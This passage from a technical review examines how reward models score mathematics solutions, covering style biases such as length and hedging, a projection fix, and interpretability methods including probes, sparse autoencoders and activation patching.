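Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, found a similar failure in a process reward model released by the Qwen team. They used it to guide seven policies through mathematics problems. At each step, the policy generated five continuations and the reward model selected one. This raised the accuracy of ordinary mathematics models by up to 70% in relative terms. It did not help three reasoning models, which write long exploratory passages before answering, and it lowered their accuracy by up to 14%.

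All seven policies were tested on the same mathematics, so subject matter can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the reward model had seen few lines such as "wait, let me check that", which are neither right nor wrong steps. Repeatedly choosing the continuation that looks most like a textbook solution could also remove the checking that makes reasoning models accurate. Dontsov and colleagues didn't test either explanation by retraining the reward model on reasoning text.

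A more direct test of style keeps the answer fixed and changes only its wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five preference-trained reward models in *One Bias After Another*. For GSM8K problems, they compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with two right ones, of about 171 and 477 words. A model that scored only correctness would prefer each right solution to the wrong one equally often, but none of the five did. An older model favored the long right solution, while several newer ones penalized length so much that they preferred the short wrong solution to the long right one more often than the reverse.

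Across several sets of questions, a hedge had a similar effect. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The team could reduce this fault without retraining. They averaged the hidden states of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the difference to a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from every state before the scalar head read it:

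$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This reduced the effects of length, hedging and answer position. It didn't work well for flattery or for a preference for particular language models' writing styles, neither of which seems to correspond to a single direction.

These five models learned from preferences, where length and confidence often accompany quality, so a reward model trained on arithmetic may not share their biases. But training on bare numerical answers doesn't teach a model how to treat a hedge, a long explanation or a friendly tone, so it may not ignore these features when they first appear. Fein and colleagues' method could measure their effect on its scores with little effort.

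### Looking inside trained reward models

Researchers can rule out a candidate rule by testing inputs and outputs, but they can't list every other rule that fits the results. Some therefore examine the network's internal states to find what the scores depend on.

Dontsov and colleagues tried two methods on the Qwen reward model. They first trained a linear regression at each of its 28 layers to predict the final score from the hidden state. For steps written by ordinary mathematics models, the regressions on early layers predicted almost nothing, and accuracy rose only in the second half of the network. For steps written by reasoning models, the regression on the second layer explained over 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers have done little processing, so this suggests that surface features are enough to predict how the reward model rates reasoning text. It doesn't prove that the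 reward model uses those features, because they could just correlate with whatever it does use.

The second method, a *sparse autoencoder*, rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers hope that each item, called a feature, corresponds to something a person can recognise. The team learned 32,768 features for each layer and searched the fifteenth layer for those that were consistently more active on reasoning models' text than on other text. Of the 50 they found, 10 responded to mathematical expressions, terms or the structure of mathematical discussion, and 40 to formatting such as blank space, punctuation and special characters.

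The paper reports this as 80% of features responding to formatting, but the 40 features are only about 0.1% of the layer's total. They are a biased sample, because the search looked for differences between two groups of policies that write in different styles, and formatting is an obvious one. The figure describes what activates these features, not how much they affect the score. It is reasonable evidence that the reward model detects the unfamiliar style, and much weaker evidence that it bases its scores for mathematics on formatting. Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one reward model and that deciding what a feature responds to is partly subjective.

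A scalar head seems to offer a simpler way to find the source of a score. Each layer of the network adds two vectors to the hidden state, one from its attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and one from its feed-forward part, which processes it further. Call these vectors $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, and let $h_0$ be the state before the first layer. The score is then an exact sum:

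$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\left(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\right) + b.$$

This treats a final rescaling step as part of $w$. Each part's contribution to the score can therefore be calculated directly. In *reward-lens*, a software library for this kind of analysis, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the parts with the largest contributions also affect the score most when they are changed. He studied two reward models trained on preferences rather than on problems with exact answers. For each pair of answers, he replaced a single part's output for one answer with its output for the other and measured the change in score.

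The two rankings of the parts didn't match. Their average rank correlation was −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 means perfect agreement. In one example, the feed-forward parts of the last three layers made the largest contributions, but replacing the feed-forward part of the first layer changed the score most. This can happen because everything later in the network depends on the first layer, while a late layer's contribution may duplicate information that reaches the head by another route.

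Nadaf made this comparison on only three pairs of answers for each model, so the exact correlations mean little. The warning holds regardless, because the equation shows how a score adds up for one input, not what would happen if some part changed. This limitation also weakens the formatting result, since a feature that contributes directly to the score may still have little effect when removed.

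Changing the model's internal states in the running example could give a clearer answer. Researchers could give a reward model trained on sums the problem 17 × 24 + 9, but replace its internal states at "24" with those it produces for "25". If the model works out the answer, it should now score 434 above 417. If the order doesn't change, the model may be using a shortcut, or the replacement may have missed the states that carry the number. Repeating this layer by layer could show where the calculation takes place. Changing the question itself takes much less work, though, and is a good first test of whether the score depends on the numbers at all.
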